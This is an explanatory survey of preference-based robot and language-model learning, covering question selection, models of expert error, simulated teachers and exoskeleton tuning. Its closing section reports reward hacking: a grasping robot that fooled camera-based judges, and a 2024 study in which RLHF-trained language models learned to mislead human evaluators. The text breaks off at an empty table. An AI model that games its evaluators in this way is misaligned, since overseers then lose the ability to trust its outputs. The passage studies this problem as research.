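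P(A preferred to B) = Φ((*d*(B) − *d*(A)) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value and σ sets how often the expert errs. With σ at 1, the expert picks the closer run 84% of the time when the distances differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 2. Every answer makes some target policies more likely and others less. The program represents the distribution by a sample of policies, and the agent finally uses the most probable one in the sample.

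Wilson and colleagues tried two rules for choosing questions. Query by disagreement draws a starting state and two policies from the current distribution, and redraws until the two policies are expected to behave differently enough from that state. The expert then sees a run of each. Expected belief change generates many candidate questions, works out how far each possible answer would shift the distribution, and asks the question with the largest expected shift. It takes about ten times as much computing as query by disagreement.

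In the mountain car problem, it took more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 questions chosen by expected belief change. Chosen questions also helped considerably in balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks, random policies often behaved almost identically, so many random questions gave the program almost no information. But for a two-link acrobat robot, 25 random questions were already enough to find the target policy. Choosing the questions also made little difference on the bicycle, where every run began close to balance and even random pairs were easy to tell apart.

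The tenfold saving was measured with a program that answered according to the response model the learner assumed, which real people may not follow. The random questions also compared policies drawn from the initial distribution, ignoring the expert's earlier answers. Part of the saving may therefore come from showing policies that those answers had made plausible, rather than from choosing carefully among them.

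Akrour and colleagues compared their 2014 results favourably with those of Wilson and colleagues, for which they cited about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. The counts are not directly comparable because the runs differed in length. On the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues showed runs of 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, while a successful run in the 2014 experiment lasted 30,000 steps. The 2014 method needed fewer answers, but each answer could require watching much longer runs.

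### Choosing questions for people

EUS is now a common criterion in preferential Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that tune a system by asking people to compare its results, where it is called "expected utility of the best option". *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected gap between the chosen option and the best one shrinks to zero as the number of questions grows. With expected improvement, an older criterion, the gap can persist.

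Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) used the criterion with human judges and real robots in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*. They tuned between two and four settings of an existing controller, far fewer than the 121 weights searched in 2011. Three members of their laboratory each spent 15 trials teaching a small quadcopter to do a backflip, without having to define a good flip. One ended up with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one.

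EUS underestimates the harm of a bad demonstration on a real robot. The median trial took 75 seconds when the quadcopter crashed and 25 seconds when it didn't. Menn and colleagues therefore let people report a crash or reject a trial they strongly disliked. The program then ranks that trial below every successful one, so a single report after ten good trials adds ten comparisons. When a judge tuned a swinging pendulum, 4 of 20 trials failed with these reports and 8 of 20 without them. With a small weight attached, the numbers were 6 and 8. Each of these counts comes from a single series of trials, but in simulations the reports reduced crashes by up to 63%.

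They also tested whether the robot should compare each new trial with the best so far, as APRIL does, or compare two new ones. After the same number of trials, comparing with the best gave a normalised score of 0.87 and comparing two new trials gave 0.85, a small difference relative to the variation between test problems. Comparing with the best also has a built-in advantage, because it produces an answer for every new trial instead of every two. But people have to remember the best trial. When they steered a self-balancing robot by joystick, this was hard enough that some trials were used to repeat the best one, and 20 trials produced only 15 decisions.

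### Neural networks and language models

When the utility function is a neural network, the version space is too large to describe directly. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same answers and ask the expert about pairs on which they disagree. Akrour considers this too exploratory because it tries to make the learned reward accurate even for behaviour the agent will never use. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a single network and tracks uncertainty about its weights along only a few directions. The program trains the network on some initial answers, records how its weights move during training, and extracts the main directions of movement. It then keeps a probability distribution along these directions, updates it after every answer, and uses it to choose the next question.

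Other recent methods choose questions differently. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses the pair whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward weights. Its robot also tries to direct which features the person pays attention to, because a person who overlooks a feature gives no information about it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects many trajectories before asking anything, then selects the most informative comparisons as a batch. Several people can answer at the same time, and the robot doesn't have to stop after each run, but an answer can't influence the other questions in its batch.

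For language models, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) mixes comparisons between strong answers with comparisons whose outcome is uncertain. A parameter sets the balance, much as the diversity weight did in 2011. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares selection rules on a language model whose internal features stay fixed while only a weighted sum of them is learned. The 2011 robots had the same form of utility function, and using it lets the researchers prove how many answers their method needs.

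It is less clear that choosing questions helps language models in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Other models judged the answers. Chosen pairs gave no consistent advantage over random ones, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long. The clearest benefit was stability. Under one judge, when the small model Gemma-2B learned to avoid harmful answers, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs but stayed level with chosen pairs. The average for random pairs combines very different runs, some of which collapsed.

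Their random pairs came from the current model's own answers, so even a random choice compared relevant behaviour. Wilson and colleagues drew their random pairs from policies that had learned nothing, which probably explains part of the contrast with the mountain car. Similarly, a 2024 method that Akrour describes picks questions at random from the agent's most recent trajectories and does better than methods that search for disagreement, although Akrour wonders whether people can rank such similar runs.

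The result is also narrower than the title suggests. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule picks prompts on which the model's answers are uncertain, but then picks the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The model already predicts the outcomes of these pairs with the most certainty, so the experiment provides little evidence about criteria such as EUS, which favor a candidate for the chance that it turns out better than expected.

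## Allowing for the expert's mistakes

APRIL assumes that the expert's answers are correct. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, reports that this assumption failed when they tried the method on a real robot. In a version space, a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the expert's true utility function. Allowing slack in the fit reduces this problem but doesn't account for how likely a mistake is. In 2013 and 2014, the same group therefore gave every utility function a probability, using a model of how experts make mistakes.

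### Early and late mistakes

Mistakes are most likely at the beginning and end of training. At first, all the demonstrations are poor. An expert who sees one robot spin on the spot and another get stuck at a wall may think neither is any closer to the goal and pick one almost at random. Near the end, all the demonstrations are good and differ only slightly. Akrour and colleagues warn that people in either phase may feel they get little back for their effort. They then answer less consistently, which leads to worse demonstrations.

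If the expert can't tell bad runs from very bad ones, only the exact target behaviour stands out, and the robot has to find it by luck. The expert's ability to tell good runs from very good ones matters too. In one simulation, the program playing the expert ranked runs by how soon they reached the goal and gave no credit for staying there. The robot kept exploring long after it had found the goal, which Akrour and colleagues tentatively attribute to this way of ranking.

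### Three models of preference noise

Let z be the true utility of the first run minus that of the second. A noise model gives the probability that the expert prefers the first run, given z.

- The Gaussian model adds a random error from a bell curve to z, and the expert goes by the sign of the result. The probability is Φ(z/σ), where σ is the typical size of the error.
- The Luce–Shepard model gives 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an adjustable scale T, called the temperature.
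- The ridge model of 2013 and 2014 has a threshold δ (delta). If the utilities differ by more than δ, the expert always answers correctly. Within the threshold, the probability is ½ + z/(2δ), a straight line from 0 to 1.

The table compares them at δ = 0.5, with σ = 0.38 and T = 0.24 chosen so that all three agree at a gap of 0.2. The last column is for the next step, in which δ is unknown.

| Utility gap z | Gaussian | Luce–Shepard | Ridge, δ = 0.5 | Ridge, averaged over δ from 0 to 1 |
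|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 89% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |

For small gaps in utility, the choice of model hardly matters. For large gaps, the Gaussian and Luce–Shepard models always allow some chance of a mistake, while the ridge model allows none. Akrour and colleagues chose the ridge model partly because its parameter δ has the same unit as utility, which makes it easier to set than the other models' σ or T.

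### When nobody knows the threshold

The robot doesn't know δ, so Akrour and colleagues treat every value from 0 to some maximum M as equally likely and average over them. Take a positive z below M. For every δ smaller than z, the answer is certain. For every larger δ, the straight line applies. The average is

P(z) = (1/M) · [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫ᶻᴹ (½ + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

The first integral is z and the second is (M − z)/2 + (z/2) · log(M/z), with the natural logarithm. Adding them and dividing by M gives

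P(z) = ½ + (z/2M) · (1 + log(M/|z|))

The bars around z make the formula work for negative gaps as well. If the gap exceeds M in either direction, the answer is certain.

For a gap of 0.2, a fixed δ of 0.5 gives ½ + 0.2/1 = 0.70. Averaging over δ with M = 1 gives ½ + 0.1 × (1 + log 5) = 0.76, even though the average δ is still 0.5. The result is higher because a fifth of the possible thresholds lie below 0.2, where the expert makes no mistakes.

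The user still has to choose M. If the time fractions in each description add up to 1 and the weights w have length 1, the utilities of two runs can differ by at most √2, or about 1.41. Setting M to half this maximum means assuming that the expert never misranks runs whose utilities differ by more than M.

Akrour and colleagues use a separate δ for each answer. With one δ for the whole session, a single large mistake could keep the robot from finding a utility function that fits all the other answers. Separate thresholds also suit an expert who changes their mind, or several people taking turns. A drawback the papers do not mention is that the robot cannot use earlier answers to estimate the next threshold, so it uses the same formula for the hundredth answer as for the first, however reliable the expert has been. With this formula, the robot learns only the expert's preferences, although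 the papers describe it as gradually modelling the expert's competence.

### Probabilities for utility functions

Before the first answer, every direction of w is equally likely. Each answer then multiplies the probability of w by the chance that an expert with those weights would have given it:

p(w) ∝ P(z₁(w)) · P(z₂(w)) · … · P(zₜ(w))

Here zᵢ(w) is the utility, according to w, of the preferred run in the i-th comparison minus that of the other run. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. This updated distribution is called the posterior.

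Suppose only two utility functions are possible, one that rewards exploring and one that rewards following walls, and the expert wants exploring. M is 1. In the first comparison, the two functions rank the runs in opposite orders, each with a gap of 0.2, and the expert answers wrongly. The odds are now 0.76 to 0.24, or 3.2 to 1, in favour of wall-following. In the second comparison, the functions again rank the runs in opposite orders, this time with a gap of 0.5, and the expert answers correctly. That answer gives odds of 12 to 1 for exploring, so the combined odds are 3.8 to 1 for exploring despite the earlier mistake. A strict version space would have discarded the right function after the first comparison.

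The model can also handle an expert who finds neither run better. In one version, the expert could indicate a tie by touching a sensor on the side of the robot, and the program then recorded both possible rankings. This favours functions that give the two runs similar values. A function that rates the runs equally gets a factor of ½ × ½ = 0.25, while a function with a gap of 0.5 gets only 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.07.

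The robot approximates the posterior with a large random sample of utility functions and updates their probabilities after each answer. As answers accumulate, a few functions hold nearly all the probability, and the sample becomes too coarse. In simulations with 10,000 functions, Akrour and colleagues drew a new sample whenever the effective number of functions (1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities) fell below 2,000. After 60 rankings, an earlier version without this step had reached the target in only 75% of its 41 runs, and they attribute the failures to the sample.

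### Choosing demonstrations as if the expert were always right

The robot still picks each demonstration by its expected utility of selection, which assumes that the expert will choose the better run. If the expert chooses the worse run, the loss is the difference in utility between the two. The average loss is this difference times the chance of a mistake, shown here for M = 1.

| Gap | Chance of a mistake | Average loss |
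|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.048 |
| 0.28 | 18% | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The expert often misranks similar runs, but those mistakes do little harm, and the more harmful mistakes about very different runs are rare. The loss peaks at a gap of about 0.28M, where it is M/19.6. Akrour and colleagues prove that a robot that ignores mistakes when choosing a pair of runs loses at most M/19.6 compared with asking the best possible question. When M is ½, this limit is about 0.025, which is small compared with a possible range of 1.41.

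The robot still allows for mistakes when it interprets the answer. The bound covers only one question at a time. It also assumes that the robot chooses both runs, but in practice one of them is the best run so far. It does not limit how many extra rankings the robot will need because of the expert's mistakes.

### A real robot with fallible experts

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on an e-puck, the small robot that had to approach another robot's lights. They acted as the experts. After each run, they touched the robot's front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse. They set M to ½, and the robot used a sample of 50,000 utility functions.

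In all five runs of the experiment, the robot's policy reached the goal after five rankings. One run included the mistaken ranking described earlier, from which the robot recovered one iteration later. The researchers say this mistake occurred at the third ranking, but they also attribute a drop in average performance at the sixth to a mistake in one run. That explanation is hard to reconcile with such a quick recovery.

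The experiment shows that people can train a real robot this way, and that they make mistakes even when they designed the system. The researchers did not repeat the experiment without the noise model, so it's unclear whether the model was responsible for the recovery. They also call the task easy, since the robot could reach the goal without losing sight of the lights.

### The cost of underestimating the expert

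A more careful test used a simulated grid of 25 squares, with 21 runs per setting. The robot had to reach a corner square, and each move failed half the time. The true utility was 1 in that corner and halved with every step away. A program gave the answers, with mistakes drawn from the ridge model.

Akrour and colleagues varied M_E, which determined how often the simulated expert made mistakes, and M_A, the value of M that the robot assumed. Each was ¼, ½ or 1, and M_A was never below M_E, so the robot either judged the expert's reliability correctly or underestimated it.

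The expert's actual reliability mattered most. Even when it assumed the worst (M_A = 1), a robot with a good expert (M_E = ¼) learned faster than one that correctly assumed its expert was mediocre (M_E = M_A = ½). But the robot's assumption also affected the expert, who made more mistakes with M_A = 1 than with M_A = ¼ when M_E was fixed at ¼.

The formula helps to explain this. Suppose two utility functions rank a pair of runs in opposite orders, each with a utility gap of 0.1. If M_A is ¼, one answer shifts the odds between the functions by a factor of 7.6. If M_A is 1, the factor is only 2, so the robot needs three such answers to learn as much. In the meantime, it keeps showing the expert poor runs that hardly differ. An expert with M_E at ¼ misranks 36% of pairs whose utilities differ by 0.02, but only 1% of pairs whose utilities differ by 0.2. A robot that learns faster soon asks about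 pairs that are easier to rank.

In *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag (2013) concludes that a robot should allow for some mistakes by the expert, but not too many. This advice is one-sided, because the experiment didn't test a robot that overestimated its expert. Such a robot could do worse under the ridge model, because if M_A is too low, a mistake can exceed it, and the true utility function then gets a probability of zero.

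### Inconsistent or incompetent

Akrour and colleagues state that the robot cannot distinguish an expert's competence from consistency. They call an expert competent if the preferences serve the expert's goal, and consistent if the preferences agree with one another.

Suppose one expert wants the robot to explore but always mistakes wall-following for exploring, and another really wants wall-following. Both rank the policies the same way, so the robot learns to follow walls in either case. No number of rankings can reveal the first expert's error.

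But a robot can measure the expert's consistency by asking the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge pairs of language model answers, then to judge the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If mistakes were independent and equally likely each time, this would mean a 20% chance of a mistake per judgement, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People were less consistent when their first preference had been slight, as all three noise models predict. The study used only the strong preferences to test its own models.

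Such inconsistency is probably normal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets in which people scored language model answers, and looked for cases where the same person's scores for similar answers to similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. It found that such cases were routine for the typical participant, not just for a few unreliable ones.

A competent expert can also look inconsistent to the robot. If a preference depends on something missing from the descriptions, such as whether a run ended near the green zone, the robot can only treat that preference as noise.

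### Simulated teachers

Testing a learning method with people is slow, so most researchers use programs that answer from a known reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that perfect answers make such tests unrealistic, and introduces simulated teachers that make particular kinds of mistakes. Each teacher compares two short pieces of behaviour, called segments.

| Teacher | How it answers |
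|---|---|
| Oracle | prefers the segment with the higher summed reward |
| Stochastic | follows the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | reverses the correct answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | gives no answer if both segments are poor |
| Equal | declares a tie if the summed rewards are close |
| Myopic | multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step back from the end |

Skip and Equal correspond roughly to the two difficult phases of training, but these teachers decline to choose rather than guess. The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stochastic. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, Skip and Equal were even more useful than Oracle. These results support letting an expert say that neither run is better.

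The Mistake teacher also exposes a weakness of the ridge model. This teacher errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones, like a person who presses the wrong button. With M at ½, one mistake on a pair whose utilities differ by 0.6 would permanently rule out the true utility function.

Current work still relies on these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* applies a randomly chosen fault to each answer, at two levels that change 16% and 28% of the answers. These rates are plausible for people. Rajaram and colleagues cite disagreement of about 25% between human judges, although some of that may reflect different tastes. They also report that learning can suffer significantly even when only 10% of the answers are wrong.

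How the mistakes are distributed may matter as much as how many there are. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* simulated teachers whose mistakes depended on which pair of runs they were comparing, for example on how similar the two runs were. It tested a method that filters out suspicious answers but was designed for mistakes spread evenly over all pairs. In most settings, methods with no filter did better. Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to recognise because a learner can treat the pattern as part of the teacher's preference.

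Another approach limits how much one answer can affect the fit. If the learned function puts a pair in the wrong order by a difference of 10, the logistic penalty is about 10. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the penalty 1 − tanh(α*d*), where *d* is the difference in favour of the preferred run and α sets the steepness. This penalty never exceeds 2. The penalties for an answer and its opposite always add up to 2, so if 20% of the answers about a pair are wrong, its average penalty is 1 − 0.6 · tanh(α*d*), which still favours the correct order. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for a very large α, mistakes leave the best solution unchanged if some reward function fits all the true preferences and the expert is right more than half the time on every pair. In three standard control tasks, the new penalty did at least as well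 as the logistic one.

### When people judge by something else

More than half of people's answers can contradict the reward that researchers take as the truth. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that human answers contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one dataset about a robot hand and 55% in another. Pure guessing would contradict it in only about half the cases, so the 60% rate suggests that people were judging by something other than the reward, although the paper treats the contradictions as noise. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most of the five volunteers sometimes preferred the segment with the lower total reward because the other looked clumsy, even though the totals were on the screen.

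Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. In the corridor of four squares, each move has a reward of −1 and leaving by the exit adds 100, so the best possible total is 97 from the first square and 99 from the third. One robot moves from the first square to the third, and another moves from the third back to the first. Both collect −2, so a model based on summed reward predicts an even split. The first robot's regret is 0, because it can still reach the best total of −2 + 99 = 97. The second robot's regret is 4, because it could have got 99 and can now get only −2 + 97 = 95. With the usual logistic formula, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first robot.

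To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards of a delivery game on a grid and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They measured each model by its average logistic penalty, for which a coin toss scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret predicts people better, but neither model predicts them well. A score of 0.57 means the regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%. Ties account for some of the high penalties, because no model can score better than 0.69 on a tie.

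When a program learned from a small set of preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model, but with large sets both models always did. The models are equivalent if two runs start in the same state, reach an end state and involve no chance. The 2011 runs stopped after a fixed time, so an expert might prefer a robot that was about to reach the green zone even if it had collected no more reward than the other robot.

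*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when the expert's rankings reflect regret but the program is built to assume they reflect summed reward. The program can then treat regret as reward. In the corridor, it would learn a reward of 0 for each forward move and −2 for each backward move. Going straight to the exit would still be the best policy, but the learned numbers would not be the game's rewards.

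### Changing the question

Researchers can also try to make people follow the model, instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in a similar delivery game. Showing people each segment's summed reward or regret moved their answers significantly towards the corresponding model, in groups of about 40. This is only a proof of concept, because nobody has these figures when the reward is unknown. Training people to calculate either quantity also worked, in groups of ten. When they then judged a new game, the training still had an effect for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because regret was tiring to calculate.

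Rewording the question had smaller effects. In groups of nine, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of asking which path people preferred moved answers significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to move answers towards a third model moved them towards regret instead.

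The program didn't always learn better when people's preferences matched a model more closely. People trained to judge by summed reward did so, but the rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model, under which preferences don't always determine the reward. For example, adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change any preference between segments of equal length, but it can make a robot avoid the exit to keep collecting reward.

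The regret model has no such gap, but it assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true where people have less expertise. They designed their game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, and regret still predicted people's answers better than summed reward did.

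## What is asked of an expert who can judge but not solve the task

Knox and colleagues designed their delivery game to be easier to judge than to solve. Preference-based policy learning assumes that the same is true of tasks that weren't designed that way, such as controlling a swarm. How much easier judging is depends on what the expert has to do to rank policies.

### Four levels of expertise

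In 2014, Akrour and colleagues sorted learning methods by how much skill they require from the expert. The table lists the methods from most to least demanding and adds what each would involve in the maze.

| The expert supplies | In the maze | Method |
|---|---|---|
| a reward for every state | a number for every place the robot can be | ordinary reinforcement learning |
| a solution | a recorded drive from the start to the green zone | inverse reinforcement learning |
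| a correction | the robot's last run with a better turn at one corner | co-active learning |
| a ranking | "this run was better than that one" | preference-based learning |

The robot has to do more when the expert supplies less. If the expert provides rewards, the robot only has to compute the best policy for them. With rankings, it has to work out what the expert wants, find behaviour that provides it and choose demonstrations worth asking about. In co-active learning, the expert also does the exploring by improving a run. Akrour and colleagues point out that this avoids the main weakness of the interactive methods, which can get trapped at a local optimum when the robot explores too little.

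The order makes sense for swarm robots, but it doesn't hold for every task. Anyone can give a reward of 1 to a solved Rubik's cube and 0 to every other position, though this reward gives a learner little guidance. Judging which of two scrambled cubes is closer to being solved takes much more skill, because a cube with one finished side may need more moves than one that looks thoroughly mixed.

The same problem arises in the maze. A robot that ends up next to the green zone but behind a wall may have further to drive than one that is halfway across the maze on the right path. An expert who doesn't know the route could easily rank them in the wrong order. Ranking takes little skill when one of the runs succeeds or when progress is obvious, but when both runs fail, it can take almost as much skill as solving the task.

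### What a ranking still demands

Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the expert only needs to know whether one behaviour is better able to reach the goal than another. They concluded that their method learns "without any assumptions on the level of expertise of the teacher". By 2014 they were more cautious, writing that methods of this kind still assume "dedicated experts" who take the time to watch the robot and rank its runs reliably.

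An expert who can judge but not solve the task still has to see what matters in a run. Akrour and colleagues next wanted to find out whether Nao, their humanoid robot, could learn to grasp a soft plastic glass. Nao had no touch sensors and would have to rely on its camera, which they expected to be a challenge for the expert too. A firm grip and one that is about to slip can look the same on video.

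The expert also has to remember the best run so far. Akrour and colleagues considered it less demanding to compare each new run with that one than to watch two new runs each time. But if the best run was the fifth, the expert last saw it 15 runs ago by the time the robot is on its twentieth.

Given the kinds of mistakes described above, the expert also has to be able to tell poor runs apart at the start of training. The expert's preferences have to serve the goal too, since an expert who favours the wrong thing can still answer consistently.

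Wilson and colleagues raised a different objection to the 2011 method, that it requires the expert to know the expected performance of the demonstrated policies, which a single run may not show. This objection is weak for the maze, where the robot always starts from the same place and a policy always responds to the same readings in the same way.

The number of runs the expert sees matters more when luck affects the outcome. Suppose policy A reaches the exit on 80% of its runs and policy B on 50%. If the expert sees one run of each, there is a 40% chance that only A succeeds and a 10% chance that only B does. So when the outcomes differ, the worse policy looks better in one case out of five, even though the expert judged both runs correctly. If the expert counts the successes in three runs of each policy, the worse policy looks better in about one in seven of the cases where the counts differ,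 but the expert has to watch three times as many runs.

Wilson and colleagues instead show the expert short runs, usually ten steps long, from the same starting state. The expert has to judge whether a fragment is a good beginning rather than assess a whole policy. Akrour and colleagues replied in 2014 that this requires a different kind of expertise, because someone has to know which starting states are interesting. They also conceded that their own long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely.

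### Programs in the expert's place

The early experiments show little about whether people can meet these demands, because programs did most of the ranking. The program that ranked the maze runs could, in a sense, judge the task but not solve it, since it could not have driven the robot. But it had access to the true objective and the robot's exact position, and it had perfect memory.

Wilson and colleagues' simulated expert was even less like the intended user, because it already had a solution. It compared each run with a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand to be nearly optimal.

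### Teaching a backflip

A person can easily recognise a backflip but could hardly produce one by setting the three motors of a simulated one-legged robot from moment to moment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught this robot, Hopper, to do backflips by comparing pairs of one- to two-second video clips, which are short enough to put little strain on memory. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour and so in under four seconds each on average, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, Hopper meanwhile gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

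The researchers were the judges, so they understood the algorithm and may have answered with it in mind. They had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function, which multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends partly on height. The robot that learned from it could flip too, though OpenAI describes the result as a lot less elegant. Judging was quicker and, in the researchers' opinion, led to a better flip. But because the researchers could also write a formula for a backflip, the experiment doesn't show that people can teach a robot something they couldn't have specified.

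Christiano and colleagues also hired contractors who didn't know the algorithm and gave them only one or two sentences about each benchmark task. On the simulated robots, people's answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as a program's answers based on the true reward. In the video game Qbert, however, the agent never got past the first level with human answers, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing.

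Later researchers trained agents to do double backflips, and *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports success with 300 human answers. The main obstacle was the form of the reward. An agent whose reward function scored each moment separately failed to learn the trick, because a single moment doesn't show how many turns came before it, although anyone watching can count them.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a double backflip learned from 1,032 preferences, which took 34 minutes to collect. The researchers also taught a two-legged robot to do the splits with 616 preferences in 40 minutes. These totals are hard to compare with the 300 answers because each comparison was between groups of behaviours and produced several preferences. The researchers also explored the robot's behaviours and chose the groups, so they steered the search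 towards what they wanted. That takes more skill than ranking whatever behaviours the robot shows.

### Comparing gaits from inside an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that supports or moves the wearer's limbs. Its wearers are nearly ideal examples of experts who can judge a solution but not produce one. They can feel whether a gait is comfortable but couldn't specify the joint movements that produce it.

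Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* with Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints. Three able-bodied volunteers each completed 20 trials, in which a program chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial, they reported whether they preferred it to the previous one, and they could ask for longer or shorter steps.

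The program then picked the three step lengths with the highest, middle and lowest estimated utility. The volunteers walked with all three in random order and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three volunteers' rankings matched the program's. Guessing would produce this result about once in 216 attempts, although the best and worst of such a wide range may not be hard to tell apart. One volunteer did two further tests, each varying two features of the gait at once, and the blind rankings again matched the program's.

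Some of this success may be due to the requests for longer or shorter steps, which are corrections rather than rankings. In simulations by Tucker and colleagues, such requests always improved learning. The volunteers compared each gait only with the previous one because, according to the researchers, people have trouble remembering more than two trials at once. This limit on memory is a problem for methods such as APRIL, in which the best run so far may be many trials back.

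*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the approach to more gait features, with six able-bodied volunteers. Each consistently preferred gaits with either more static stability or more dynamic stability. People can therefore disagree with one another and still judge their own comfort consistently.

Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri used only 12 comparisons per person in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025). Eight healthy volunteers walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another pattern, then said which pattern was better. The program fitted a weighted sum of six features, the same form of utility function as in 2011.

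Afterwards, the volunteers consistently preferred their own pattern to an altered version of it. But the alterations were large, changing the peak torque by 2 newton-metres when the range used in the experiment was 3. Stronger evidence comes from the exoskeleton's measurements, which showed that volunteers favoured patterns in which the motors assisted their movements rather than resisting them.

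*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) describes a much longer procedure, with 100 comparisons for each walking speed. Nine healthy adults took part. Six used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, including three who used both. They also rated each setting, and if they preferred the one they had rated lower, they repeated the current rating and the comparison until the two agreed. This makes the data more consistent, but the final answers no longer show how often people contradict themselves.

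The wearer is the best judge of comfort, while researchers can measure whether other goals, such as saving energy, are met. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 healthy people adjusted four settings of a hip exoskeleton by themselves until they were satisfied. They tried about 30 combinations in 11 minutes, and walking with their favourite took 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton providing no assistance. They didn't need a program to search for them, so with only four settings, judging the assistance is hardly different from finding good settings.

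Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds of comparisons. They report a validation accuracy of 90.7% for the preferred settings, and that wearers used 14.5% to 15.4% less energy than when walking unassisted. The energy savings in these two studies show that the wearers' preferred settings were useful, but not that they were better than those an engineer would have chosen, because the savings are measured against unassisted walking.

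*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one participant who walked with each setting of a motorised ankle for 23 seconds and ranked it as better or worse than the one before. In a final comparison, the participant preferred the setting where the search had started to the one it had found. We can't tell from a single case whether the rankings or the search were at fault. Still, the good results from other studies may not carry over to people with impaired movement, for whom devices such as Atalante are intended, because most of those studies tested healthy people.

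Engineers who tune a machine by eye can be in the same position as the wearers. In the study by Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, three laboratory members each taught a quadcopter to flip and ended up with three different flips. An outsider could check each flip only against the taste of the person who taught it.

### When the judge is convinced but wrong

When a behaviour has to achieve something in the world, the expert must be able to tell whether it succeeded, not just which behaviour they prefer. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. More rankings of the same kind can't correct this error, because if evaluators keep preferring such runs, the utility function can fit every ranking and still reward the wrong behaviour.

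In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this problem. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and asked people to check the models' output before and after training.

The 35 people who checked answers were experienced readers. They had the passage and three minutes for each question. The 10 who checked programs were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

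The training rewarded the models for what evaluators were likely to approve. For the questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

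Training barely made the models more accurate, but it made people worse at judging them.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
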